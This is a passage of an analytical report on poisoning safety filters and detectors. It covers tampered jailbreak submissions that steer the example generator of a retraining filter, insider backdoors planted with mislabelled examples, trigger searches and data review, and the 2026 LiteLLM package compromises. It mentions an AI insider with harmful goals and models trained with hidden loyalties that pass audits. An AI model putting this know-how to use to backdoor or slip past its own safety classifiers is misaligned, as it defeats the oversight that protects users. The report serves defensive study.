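It is rarely practical to stop retraining a detector, although that would be the simplest way to stop gradual poisoning. Kravchik and colleagues cite research in which a detector trained on recordings from an industrial testbed became useless on later recordings from the same testbed. Operators can instead compare each new version of the detector with a reference that an attacker's recent activity cannot change.

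**Frozen reference data** is a set of trusted measurements that doesn't change when the detector retrains. An operator might want an alarm when average traffic on a link rises by more than 10%. If traffic grows by 5% a week and the operator compares each week with the previous one, the alarm never sounds. If the operator compares each week with a frozen reference instead, the alarm sounds in the second week, when the total increase passes 10%.

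Legitimate traffic growth eventually sets off the same alarm. If traffic grows 1% a week, it is more than 10% above the reference by the tenth week. Somebody then has to find out where the growth came from before updating the reference. If the operator updates it automatically, it becomes another moving baseline. The reference must also be clean from the start, which is hard to guarantee for data taken from a live network.

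The operator can also keep a frozen set of simulated attacks and run it against every new version before deploying it. The results need to be reported separately for each route. If poisoning cuts the detection rate on one route from 96% to 50% and leaves the other 143 unchanged, the overall rate falls by only about 0.3 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation. Testing only on normal traffic would be even less likely to expose the poisoning, since the attacks in the industrial studies were designed to leave the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged.

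**Drift alarms** warn the operator that the data or the detector has changed more than expected. Average traffic is only an indirect sign of the attack on PCA, because the attack worked by increasing variation. Nelson uses a more direct measure, which is how much the residual grows for each unit of traffic added to a route. On clean data, this measure was high for almost every route but very low for the two between Chicago and Los Angeles, where floods could already go unnoticed. Operators could calculate it after each retraining and investigate any route where it had dropped sharply.

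*Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a thesis from Purdue University, describes a defence that looks for the drift caused by poisoning. The defence could detect an attack in progress, but it made the anomaly detector less accurate. If an alarm halts retraining, an attacker could also trigger it repeatedly and leave the operator with an outdated detector and a growing number of false alarms, so the operator needs a way to resume retraining safely.

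**Delayed retraining** holds new data back for a few weeks before the detector learns from it. This gives staff time to discover an intrusion and discard the data from that period, but the delay removes no poisoned data by itself. It works best if staff also keep older versions of the detector to return to. The drawback is that the detector falls behind real changes in traffic. A four-week delay does little harm on a stable network, but it would hurt detection on one like Abilene, where PCA had trouble tracking the traffic even with weekly retraining. Keeping the retraining schedule secret helps less, because Kravchik and colleagues expect a patient attacker to succeed without knowing it.

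### Monitors of language-model traffic

None of the experiments above tested a monitor of language-model traffic, so their percentages do not apply to one. Whether such a monitor has the same weakness depends on how it sets its baseline. The running total of suspicion described earlier uses a fixed allowance and a fixed limit, which new traffic cannot change. If a provider recalculated the allowance from last month's average score, the monitor's tolerance would depend on past traffic, as the PCA detector's did.

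A provider may have good reason to update its baseline often, because a new model or product can change what customers ask for within days. A frozen reference would then go out of date quickly, and staff would have to approve new ones more often. Capping each account's contribution to the baseline would help against a single attacker, but much less against a campaign like those Anthropic reported, which used thousands of accounts.

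## Poisoning a filter that retrains on reported jailbreaks

An anomaly detector learns from whatever activity it monitors. Developers of some safety filters deliberately collect jailbreaks that got past the filter and retrain it to block them, so these filters also learn from outsiders' inputs.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed retraining a filter after seeing only a few examples of a new attack. A language model, the generator, reads each observed jailbreak and writes many more in the same style about other forbidden subjects. The developer labels all the jailbreaks as harmful, adds ordinary harmless requests and retrains the filter on the mixture. Without the generated examples, the filter might learn little more than the wording of the observed ones.

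Peng and colleagues tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, with Llama Guard 2 protecting GPT-4o and two smaller models. The generator, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, wrote 1,000 examples of each kind. Training the filter on one real example of each kind and the synthetic ones based on it cut the jailbreaks' success rate by 99.6%, and by 93.6% for variants that were not in the training data. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

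The number of synthetic examples made a large difference. Jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time when the researchers only repeated the real examples in training, and about 1.3% of the time when they used 1,000 synthetic examples of each kind. The choice of generator mattered less, though switching from the weakest generator to the strongest still cut the success rate by about 40%.

### Why developers want fast repairs

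Testers can find new jailbreaks very quickly. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). With fast repairs, a developer can accept that a filter will sometimes fail and try to keep each failure short:

share of time exposed = days to repair a jailbreak / days between new jailbreaks

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak every 30 days, a three-day repair leaves the model exposed 10% of the time and a 15-day repair leaves it exposed half the time.

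Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the filters against weapons misuse, predicts that highly effective universal jailbreaks will be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. The company considers such short periods tolerable because it expects someone trying to build a weapon to need a model's help for weeks or months. Peng and colleagues point out that repairing a filter quickly is much less useful when a single answer can do serious harm.

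Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its human testers, training on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deployment could add days.

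Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists this kind of retraining among the company's responses to new jailbreaks. It says the company looks for jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme that people must apply to join, offline monitoring of customers' traffic, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. The last two are easier for a stranger to reach, since almost anyone can open an account or post on a forum. Peng and colleagues had already warned that attackers who knew about such retraining might design attacks to exploit it.

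### Eighteen tampered jailbreaks

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested that possibility. The attacker can only submit jailbreaks, and cannot touch the harmless training examples or change any labels, as an insider might. But the submitted text can steer the model that writes the synthetic examples, which gives the attacker some control over what the filter learns.

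The researchers attacked their own laboratory copy of Rapid Response, not any company's production system. The filter was Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and the generators were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to write the jailbreaks.

The copy started with 900 real jailbreaks, 300 of each of three kinds. The generator wrote 1,000 examples from each group of 300, or three or four per jailbreak. The researchers then added 3,000 harmless requests. The table shows what happens if an attacker has tampered with 18 of the original jailbreaks.

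| | Total | From the attacker | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreaks | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Synthetic harmful examples | 3,000 | about 60 | 2% |
| Whole training set | 6,000 | about 60 | 1% |

The 60 is an average. Depending on which jailbreaks the system happens to use four times, 18 of them produce between 54 and 72 examples. It is also an upper limit, because the steering sometimes fails:

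poisoned examples ≈ tampered jailbreaks × 3.33 × share of attempts in which the steering works

The generator multiplies everyone's examples, so the attacker's share of the harmful examples stays at 2%. Huang and colleagues write that one crafted input can grow into hundreds of poisoned examples, but their own figure is three or four. Hundreds would fit the original experiment by Peng and colleagues, where a single observed jailbreak gave rise to 1,000 examples. A developer who reacts to the first report of a new attack therefore gives that report far more weight than the laboratory copy did. However, if that report were tampered with, the retrained filter would probably fail to block the new attack, and the developer's evaluation could reveal the problem.

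Steering the generator mattered more than having it multiply the jailbreaks. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the filter block harmless requests that mentioned a particular chatbot. The retrained filter blocked up to 98% of these requests when the attacker steered the generator, but only 6% to 9.5% when the researchers added the chatbot's name to the jailbreaks without steering.

An earlier paper, *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), reports that synthetic text from a language model with poisoned training data usually contains much less of the poison than the training data did. The poisoned subject rarely comes up because most questions put to the model have nothing to do with it. In Rapid Response, by contrast, the generator has the attacker's text in its prompt whenever it writes an example based on a tampered jailbreak.

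A developer would normally check that a submission is a real jailbreak before training on it. Huang and colleagues used a language model for this check, and it labelled 97% of the tampered jailbreaks and 90% of the originals as harmful. It also rated about 88% of the tampered jailbreaks as still serving their original harmful aim, compared with 89% of the originals. But this check only covers how a submission reads. A stricter developer would test whether each one gets a harmful answer from the protected model, and some of the tampered jailbreaks might fail.

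### False alarms and missed attacks

The toy classifier can illustrate both kinds of damage. Suppose its embedding had a third number that was 1 for requests mentioning gardening and 0 for all others, with a weight of 0 before retraining. If poisoned examples raised that weight to 2, a harmless gardening request with a total of −0.1 would rise to 1.9, and the filter would block it with a score of 0.87. If they lowered the weight to −2, adding a mention of gardening to a harmful request would reduce its total from 1.1 to −0.9, and it would pass with a score of 0.29. Scores for requests that did not mention gardening would not change.

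In the experiments, 1% poisoning was enough to make the filter flag every multiple-choice question, including those from a second collection that the attacker had not used. A correctly trained filter flagged almost none. The researchers also targeted five academic subjects, one at a time, with uneven success.

| Subject targeted | Harmless questions on it flagged |
|---|---|
| Professional law | 98% |
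| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

On other subjects, the poisoned filters flagged an average of 4.7% of harmless questions, though the attack on econometrics spilled over into related fields.

Making the filter block ordinary requests of every kind was harder, and the paper's figures for this are difficult to reconcile. The introduction reports a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, while the detailed results report 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Any of these rates would make a filter unusable, but the operator would notice within hours.

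A narrow attack is easier to overlook. Anthropic's weapons filter refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If one request in 10,000 mentions a certain company and a poisoned filter blocks 98% of those, the overall rate rises from 0.05% to about 0.06%. If the filter instead blocks 98% of requests about law, and those make up 1% of traffic, the rate rises to about 1%. Developers would need to compare false positive rates subject by subject, as with the routes on the backbone network. A rise would not prove tampering, since Anthropic's own retraining increased false positives on biology without any attacker.

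Huang and colleagues created a backdoor that let harmful requests past the filter, even though every example the attacker contributes is labelled "harmful" and would be expected to make the filter stricter. The filter learned to treat a certain harmless theme as evidence that a request was safe. With 1% poisoning, it missed up to 96% of plainly harmful requests that contained the theme. A related phrase that had never appeared in training worked just as well, at 98%, so the filter had learned more than a fixed string of words. In a test with a different theme, the poisoned filter missed 87% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for a clean one.

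The backdoor was less reliable with jailbreaks. In one version, the filter missed between 0% and 66% of them, depending on the kind. Some of the missed jailbreaks were of kinds the retraining was supposed to stop, so the developer could wrongly believe that the repair had worked. The test sets were small, with 100 harmful requests and 150 jailbreaks of each kind, but the largest effects are far larger than chance would explain.

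Huang and colleagues also examined the poisoned filter's activations. In the later layers, activations for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones when the theme was present. Adding random text of the same length had no such effect.

The backdoor does not depend on the generator. It also appeared in Llama Guard 4 and the much smaller Prompt Guard 2 when the researchers put their examples directly into the training set. A developer who dropped synthetic data and trained on raw reports would therefore still need to control what went into the training set.

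*Rapid Poison* stated in an earlier workshop abstract that both attacks flip nearly all the targeted labels. The ICML version describes the flipping as "substantial and in some cases near-complete", which fits the mixed results better.

It is unclear how far these percentages apply to a company's filter. Reported jailbreaks are only part of the training data for Anthropic's classifiers, and the poisoned filters in the study judged only prompts, not answers. But an attacker may not need to poison a large share of the data. The study always used 6,000 training examples, so it did not test whether 60 poisoned examples would still be enough among 600,000.

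### Screening the jailbreaks

Huang and colleagues first tested a defence in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite screened each jailbreak before the generator read it. The model missed 10.3% of the tampered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

At those rates, the screening model would flag about 50 of the 900 jailbreaks in the laboratory copy, 16 of them correctly. A person could read 50 reports in an afternoon. About two tampered jailbreaks would get through and produce six or seven training examples, or 0.1% of the total. The researchers did not retrain a filter on the jailbreaks that the screening model let through, so it is not known whether so few tampered examples would do harm.

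An attacker could respond by making more submissions. Getting 18 past the screening model would take about 175 attempts at the average miss rate, and that many flagged submissions should attract attention. But the miss rate reached 24% for the type of attack that was hardest to spot, which would reduce the number of attempts to about 75. The attacker in this test also wasn't trying to fool the screening model, so one who did try might need fewer.

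Removing the suspicious content from flagged jailbreak reports worked badly. In 35% of correctly flagged cases, the removal left nothing, and in 56% it left some of the tampering in place. Holding back the whole report for a person to read is safer, but it delays the filter's repair if the report describes a real new attack.

Developers could also inspect the synthetic examples before training. Harmless text labelled as harmful should be fairly easy for a second model to spot, but the examples that create a backdoor may be less obvious. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests caution, though it studied a different setting, the fine-tuning of chat models. It describes a classifier trained to sort fine-tuning data into clean examples and four kinds of poisoned ones. The classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

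### A generator that ignores instructions

The second defence replaced Gemini with Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore injected instructions. In the attack on professional law, the poisoned filter's false positive rate fell from 98% to 0%.

This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it covers one attack on one subject. The attacker used handwritten templates and did not adapt them to the new generator. Huang and colleagues call their templates a lower limit on what attackers can do, and they cite Nasr and colleagues, who defeated the same defence with adaptive attacks. Those tests involved other tasks, but their success rates suggest a rough range. At the 2% success rate of standard attacks, 18 tampered jailbreaks would yield about one poisoned example, and at the adaptive attack's 96% they would yield about 58.

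Huang and colleagues suggest that a specialised generator that is harder to steer would probably write worse examples than the most capable general models. The difference may be small, because the Meta SecAlign model they used is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the same size as the generator Peng and colleagues used for their original results, and a stronger generator improved those results only modestly.

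Another option is to keep the previous filter running beside the new one for a while and block whatever either flags. A backdoor in the new filter could then let through only requests that the old one misses, but those include the new jailbreaks that prompted the retraining. Running both filters would also produce more false positives and use more compute.

### Speed, generalisation and resistance to tampering

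Huang and colleagues conclude that rapid-response systems "cannot simultaneously achieve" fast adaptation, strong generalisation and robustness to tampering with the training data. Fast adaptation requires a developer to learn a lot from a few reports, most of them from strangers. Generalisation lets a filter recognise new attacks, but it also let the backdoor work with a phrase that was not in the training data.

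The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a system is easy to poison if it passes strangers' text to an ordinary language model and trains on the output without further checks. The researchers did not test whether poisoning becomes harder when the process is slower or the filter generalises less, which they would have needed to do to show that the three properties conflict. They also offer no mathematical proof of the conflict.

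Their own defence tests suggest that all three properties can coexist. Screening 900 short texts takes a model minutes, which is little compared with the hours Anthropic spends on training and evaluation and the days that deployment can take. Changing the generator adds no delay in principle. But neither defence has survived an adaptive test, so nobody has shown that the three properties can coexist either.

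*WAPP* (2026) describes a partly comparable system, a web firewall that learns from live traffic which inputs to accept. For one login field, it blocked all ten test attacks after training on clean traffic but none once 1% of the training data was poisoned, with no false positives to warn the operator. A combination of defences kept the attacks out even at 10% poisoning in the cases measured, but did not always leave a usable set of rules. On a free-text comment field, the firewall let through 30% of attacks even with clean data, because ordinary comments and attacks used the same punctuation. So a filter that learns from outsiders' input can resist a good deal of poisoning, at least against the attacks in that study, but may still work poorly as a filter.

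Huang and colleagues note that nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will ignore instructions in the text it reads. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). A developer may not need a guarantee if it can keep the number of poisoned examples low and undo a bad update quickly.

### Developers' responses

Before publication, Huang and colleagues notified the developers they thought might be affected and received approval to publish. The lead author is affiliated with both Anthropic and Princeton University, and another author works at Google DeepMind, so people at both companies knew the work well. No developer appears to have responded publicly to the study, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's production system ever had this weakness or whether the company has since changed how it handles reported jailbreaks.

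In December 2025, OpenAI described its own rapid response loop for the AI agent in its Atlas browser. The update it announced then responded to prompt injections found by the company's automated attackers. Outsiders have no direct way to plant training data when attacks are found in-house, but a developer that relied only on such attacks would miss the jailbreaks that only outsiders discover.

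## An insider who can edit a classifier's training data

The attacker in Huang and colleagues' experiments could only submit jailbreaks and hope that the developer's generator would turn them into useful training examples. An employee with access to the training set can write the examples and choose their labels. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, asked whether such a person could install a backdoor that testers would miss. Their attacker could also be an AI system that works inside the company and has developed harmful goals.

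An insider could instead change the software around the classifier so that it ignores certain requests. Bowers and colleagues think tampering with the data may be easier to hide, because a wrong label doesn't stand out and developers may have no standard process for reviewing data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, suspect that companies underestimate insiders and so vet the data for later stages of training less strictly than the public text used at the start. Public cases are rare. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites an incident at ByteDance as evidence that even junior staff can threaten a company's models, but little is known about what happened.

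### About 32 examples at every size

Bowers and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise requests for help with biological harm, starting from Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba. Their training sets had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and were labelled "harmless". They ran each combination three times.

With 32 such examples, almost every harmful request containing the phrase got past the classifier, whatever the size of the training set. Those examples made up 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) had found the same pattern in pre-training.

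The toy classifier suggests why the number barely depends on the amount of clean data. Suppose the third number in its embedding, which marked gardening requests earlier, is now 1 when the secret phrase is present, and again starts with a weight of 0. Each training example changes that weight by

change = −step size × (score − label) × third number

where the label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. An ordinary example has a third number of 0, so it leaves the weight alone. The harmful request at (1.2, 0.3) has a score of 0.75, so if it contains the phrase and has the label "harmless", it lowers the weight by 0.075 at a step size of 0.1. If the other weights stay fixed, 18 such examples are enough to get the request past the filter, whether the set holds 8,000 ordinary examples or 33,000. A real network shares its weights among many features, so the separation is less clean.

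The researchers also tried the attack on a copy of an internal Anthropic classifier for weapons-related requests, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. With 32 mislabelled examples, 67 of 100 harmful test requests containing the phrase got through, and with 128, all 100 did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so repeating the test with 32 examples could give a noticeably higher or lower number.

Some of the Qwen classifiers with a backdoor also missed more jailbreaks that did not contain the secret phrase, which could reveal the tampering. In other conditions the decline was small or absent, and neither tampered version of the internal classifier did much worse on Anthropic's own sets of easy and hard jailbreaks. One way of limiting the decline required 256 mislabelled examples instead of 32, which would make them easier to find, but another required no extra examples.

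Bowers and colleagues conclude that a company would probably have deployed the tampered internal classifiers. However, they measured robustness on fixed sets of attacks, and human testers who adjusted their attacks to the classifier might have noticed a weakness that these sets missed. The researchers also used only one kind of trigger, a phrase that gave the classifier a plausible reason to let the request pass. A meaningless phrase might need more training examples or reduce robustness by a different amount.

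### Why red-teaming is a weak check

Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it on its developer's behalf, find jailbreaks by trying something, seeing how the filter responds and adjusting. Their success rate is a fair measure of how hard the filter is for an outsider to beat, but developers can learn little from it about the risk from someone who already knows how to get past the filter.

If the secret trigger were ten random letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities, and AISI's automated search would have had roughly a one in 200 million chance of guessing it with 660,000 queries. The real odds may be better, because a trained classifier can also react to text that resembles its trigger. But if the classifier blocks near misses like everything else, testers can't tell when they are close.

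*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a related experiment on chat models, with similar results. The researchers trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They then questioned the models in five ways. Auditors who did not know which politician to ask about detected nothing, even when told what kind of conversation set off the behaviour. When the auditors knew the name, the best technique worked 17% of the time.

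### How much data reviewers must read

Developers can also look for the mislabelled examples themselves. If a training set of N examples contains k bad ones and reviewers read n at random, then

chance of seeing at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

If 32 of 33,000 examples are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a reviewer who reads 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The table shows the same calculation for the study's three training sets and for a hypothetical set ten times the size of the largest.

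| Training set | Share that is bad | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.4% | 99% | about 700 |
| 16,500 | 0.2% | 86% | about 1,500 |
| 33,000 | 0.1% | 63% | about 2,900 |
| 330,000 | 0.01% | 9% | about 29,500 |

For a 95% chance of finding a poisoned example, reviewers have to read about 9% of the training set, whatever its size. A larger set therefore means more work for them but no more for the attacker.

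Reviewers may read a bad example without recognising it. If they notice only half of those they read, the chance of catching at least one in the set of 33,000 falls from 63% to 39% for 1,000 readings, and from 95% to 77% for 3,000. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to test whether automated data filters still work. The same method could be used to measure how many mislabelled examples human reviewers miss.

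Reviewers are more likely to see a poisoned example if they read only examples labelled "harmless", since this backdoor needs harmful text with that label. If half of the 33,000 examples have that label, reading 1,000 of those raises the chance from 63% to about 86%.

Discovering one example of the trigger may be enough to undo the whole attack. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, staff can search the training set for it and remove every copy. A more complicated trigger, such as a style of writing, is harder to pin down from one example. But Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the attacker works only through labels, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger. The defender can learn the trigger rule by repeating the training that taught it to the model. The proof assumes the defender has those examples,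 which red-teamers and reviewers find difficult to get.

### Controls on who changes the data

Bowers and colleagues recommend only one control, which is to restrict access to the classifier's training data. They did not test it, and it would be hard to test in an experiment. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could carry out the attack but does not stop those who still have access.

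Banerjee and Aarne recommend a longer list of safeguards, also untested. It includes approval of every dataset change by more than one person, logs of those changes, storage that nobody can overwrite, and regular checks of each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Hashes and permanent storage stop someone from quietly altering a dataset after approval, but they also preserve any bad examples already in it.

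Two-person review works only if the second person reads the changes. Version history makes that practical, because the reviewer can read only what changed instead of the whole set. Suppose an insider hides 32 bad examples in an update of 500. A reviewer who reads 100 of the 500 at random has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one of them. This advantage disappears when a developer changes the written rules and regenerates all the examples, as the design of Constitutional Classifiers allows, because every example is then new.

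Senior staff are especially hard to guard against. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. They also admit that many of these measures slow down ordinary work, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them.

### Automated review of every example

A language model can review a whole training set, so poisoned examples can't escape review by being left out of a sample. Bowers and colleagues mention automated review as a possible safeguard but leave it to later work. The closest tests involve chat models rather than classifiers.

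Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. In the 33,000-example set, where 0.1% is poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain a poisoned example about 9% of the time, so the model would have to read the whole set.

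*Phantom Transfer* gives a better idea of what a full review might catch. On a standard dataset with a trigger word, a language model caught every poisoned example but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. A simple check for unusually common words caught them all with no false alarms. In a set of 33,000 examples, a 6% false positive rate would leave staff with about 2,000 clean examples to look through. The language model also began by looking for suspicious themes in a sample of 1,000 examples. If only 32 of the 33,000 were poisoned, a sample that size would contain none of them 37% of the time.

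Neither check caught more than about 6% of a subtler kind of poisoned data, which conveyed its message through the tone of harmless-looking answers. An insider who could poison only 32 examples probably couldn't use this kind effectively, because its effect depended on the share of data that was poisoned, and most of the datasets in those tests were entirely poisoned.

An auditor can also compare the model before and after training. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and both versions of the model. With all its tools, the agent detected 56% of harmful training jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The most useful single tool let the agent inspect the data, which sometimes revealed a backdoor's trigger. The agent had more trouble when only 1% of the data was bad, though that is ten times the share of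 bad data in the largest set Bowers and colleagues used.

A classifier's training set has an advantage here because another classifier can check each example's label. A classifier trained on trusted data would not have learned the secret phrase, so it should score most of the 32 requests as harmful, contradicting their labels. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of 16,500 harmless examples, staff would have about 165 other mismatches to read, far fewer than the 2,900 randomly chosen examples in the table. The true number would probably be higher, because developers include harmless examples that look dangerous. Nobody has reported testing this check against an insider.

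### Retraining on separate data

Retraining the classifier removes the backdoor only if the new training set is clean. Two teams that train on the same tampered file will both end up with a backdoored classifier.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested a version of this idea. An inspector who knows the clean training data and the training recipe trains several reference models on trusted machines, some clean and some poisoned. The inspector then measures how far the suspect model's behaviour is from theirs. The method often separated clean models from poisoned ones completely. Its most reliable form requires the model's provider to use adversarial training. Every form requires a trusted copy of the training data, but an insider may have corrupted that data.

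A developer that generates its training examples from written rules could have a second team generate another set without access to the first. It could then train a classifier on each set and block whatever either one flags. An insider with access to only one dataset could plant a phrase that fools one classifier but not the other. If the generator might be compromised, the two teams would have to use different generators.

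### Searching a finished classifier for triggers

Bowers and colleagues suggest that a language model could guess at the trigger repeatedly, using the classifier's scores as a guide. They did not try it, but others have since tested ways of finding triggers in finished models.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 models with backdoors, including safety classifiers that labelled harmful prompts safe when a certain token was present. Their simplest search added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they changed the verdict. The results for the classifiers depended on the underlying model.

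| Underlying model | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B | The trigger changed 83% to 100% of verdicts and stood out clearly |
| Qwen3-4B | 97% of random tokens also changed the verdict, so the trigger did not stand out |
| OLMo-3-7B | The trigger ranked 23rd |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The backdoor barely worked in the first place |

More sophisticated searches, which use the model's internal gradients to improve each guess, never recovered a trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

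The successes came under favourable conditions. The researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, and most of the models had learned from data that was 10% poisoned. Searching for a single-token trigger takes about 3.6 million classifications, which is feasible, but trying every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion. Bowers and colleagues used a longer phrase as their trigger.

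Ordinary words can also mislead a search for a backdoor's trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes two classifiers of film reviews, one clean and one with a backdoor. Words with strong positive or negative associations affected both so much that a standard detector would probably have flagged the clean one too. Excluding such words does not solve the problem, because it would also remove one of the trigger's words, which the backdoor had given an equally strong association.

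Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in how training changed the model's weights instead of guessing it. The method compares the suspect model with its base model and a few clean versions, then looks for a token to which the suspect has become unusually sensitive. It correctly named part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor, but only by changing the training procedure, which an insider who can edit only the data cannot do. The method is therefore promising against such an insider, although Khilar tested it on an artificial task and on models with well under a billion parameters.

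Developers who find no trigger before deployment can keep checking while the classifier is in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, have a classifier give a short reason with each verdict, then flag verdicts whose reasons have little to do with the text. On tasks that included detecting toxic comments, their method beat every other method they compared at a false positive rate of about 5%. It worked less well against attackers who had also trained the classifier to give convincing reasons. A 5% rate is also about a hundred times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's weapons filter flagged.

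## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

A safety filter depends on ordinary software to send it each request and act on its result. An attacker who controls that software doesn't need to fool the filter or corrupt its training data. LiteLLM is a widely used program of this kind, and in March and October 2026 attackers published tampered versions of it that stole passwords and keys. The tampered code could also have altered a safety filter, but LiteLLM's developers have not reported that it did.

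### What LiteLLM does

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. It takes the applications' requests in one format and forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model the company runs itself. Many teams run LiteLLM on their own machines and use it to set budgets and keep logs, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026).

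*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a gateway, also called a router, handles a request. The gateway checks that the caller has permission, picks one of its accounts with a model provider and forwards the request with that account's key. It then relays the answer and records the usage. Because the gateway holds the company's keys and handles every prompt and answer as plain text, anyone who controls it can use the keys and read or change the traffic.

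The gateway can also run safety filters, either LiteLLM's built-in ones, which it calls guardrails, or ones that customers add. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that affected custom filters. If a filter returned the whole request along with its result, the gateway could copy the sender's keys into its logs in readable form.

In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), published by the security company Wiz, reported that anyone with access to LiteLLM's feature for custom filter code could take full control of the machine. Access was sometimes easy to get, because nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no key.

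### March 2026: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran it in the automated system that tests, builds and publishes new versions of LiteLLM. On 19 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to release a tampered version of Trivy, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. SOCRadar traces the attack to an old credential that someone had replaced but not fully revoked.

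*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three causes, all in LiteLLM's build system. The system installed Trivy without specifying a version, stored long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, and ran every step in one shared environment. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, which a scanner does not need. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, present this account as their current understanding.

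At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of Python software that programmers install from. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. They bypassed LiteLLM's release system and did not change its public source code, so anyone reading the source would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* identifies this mismatch between source code and package as a risk to watch for.

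The tampered versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from the computers they ran on, and sent them to the attackers. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who used its official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, were safe because the versions of that image's components were fixed in advance.

One user discovered the attack because the attackers had made a mistake. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until the user's computer ran out of memory. The user traced the crash to LiteLLM and published the finding, which spread within the hour.

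### Forty minutes or five hours

Reports disagree about how long the tampered versions were available. The figures come from three places.

| Duration | Origin |
|---|---|
| About 40 minutes | LiteLLM's statement of how long the packages were live before PyPI quarantined them |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI's figure for the time from upload to quarantine |
| About 5 hours 20 minutes | LiteLLM's advice to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC |

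The reports of five hours probably come from the longest figure. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, but PyPI had blocked them well before that. The advice gave users a generous period to check.

The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with PyPI's records. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the first complaint 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone complained. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions. That would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, far above the usual 1,700 a minute for all LiteLLM versions together. Spread over 152 minutes, the downloads average about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate. PyPI ran the quarantine and kept the records, so its figure of about two and a half hours is the best available.

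Downloads do not equal victims. An automated build system may install the same package many times a day, and each installation counts.

### The count of 2,500 organisations

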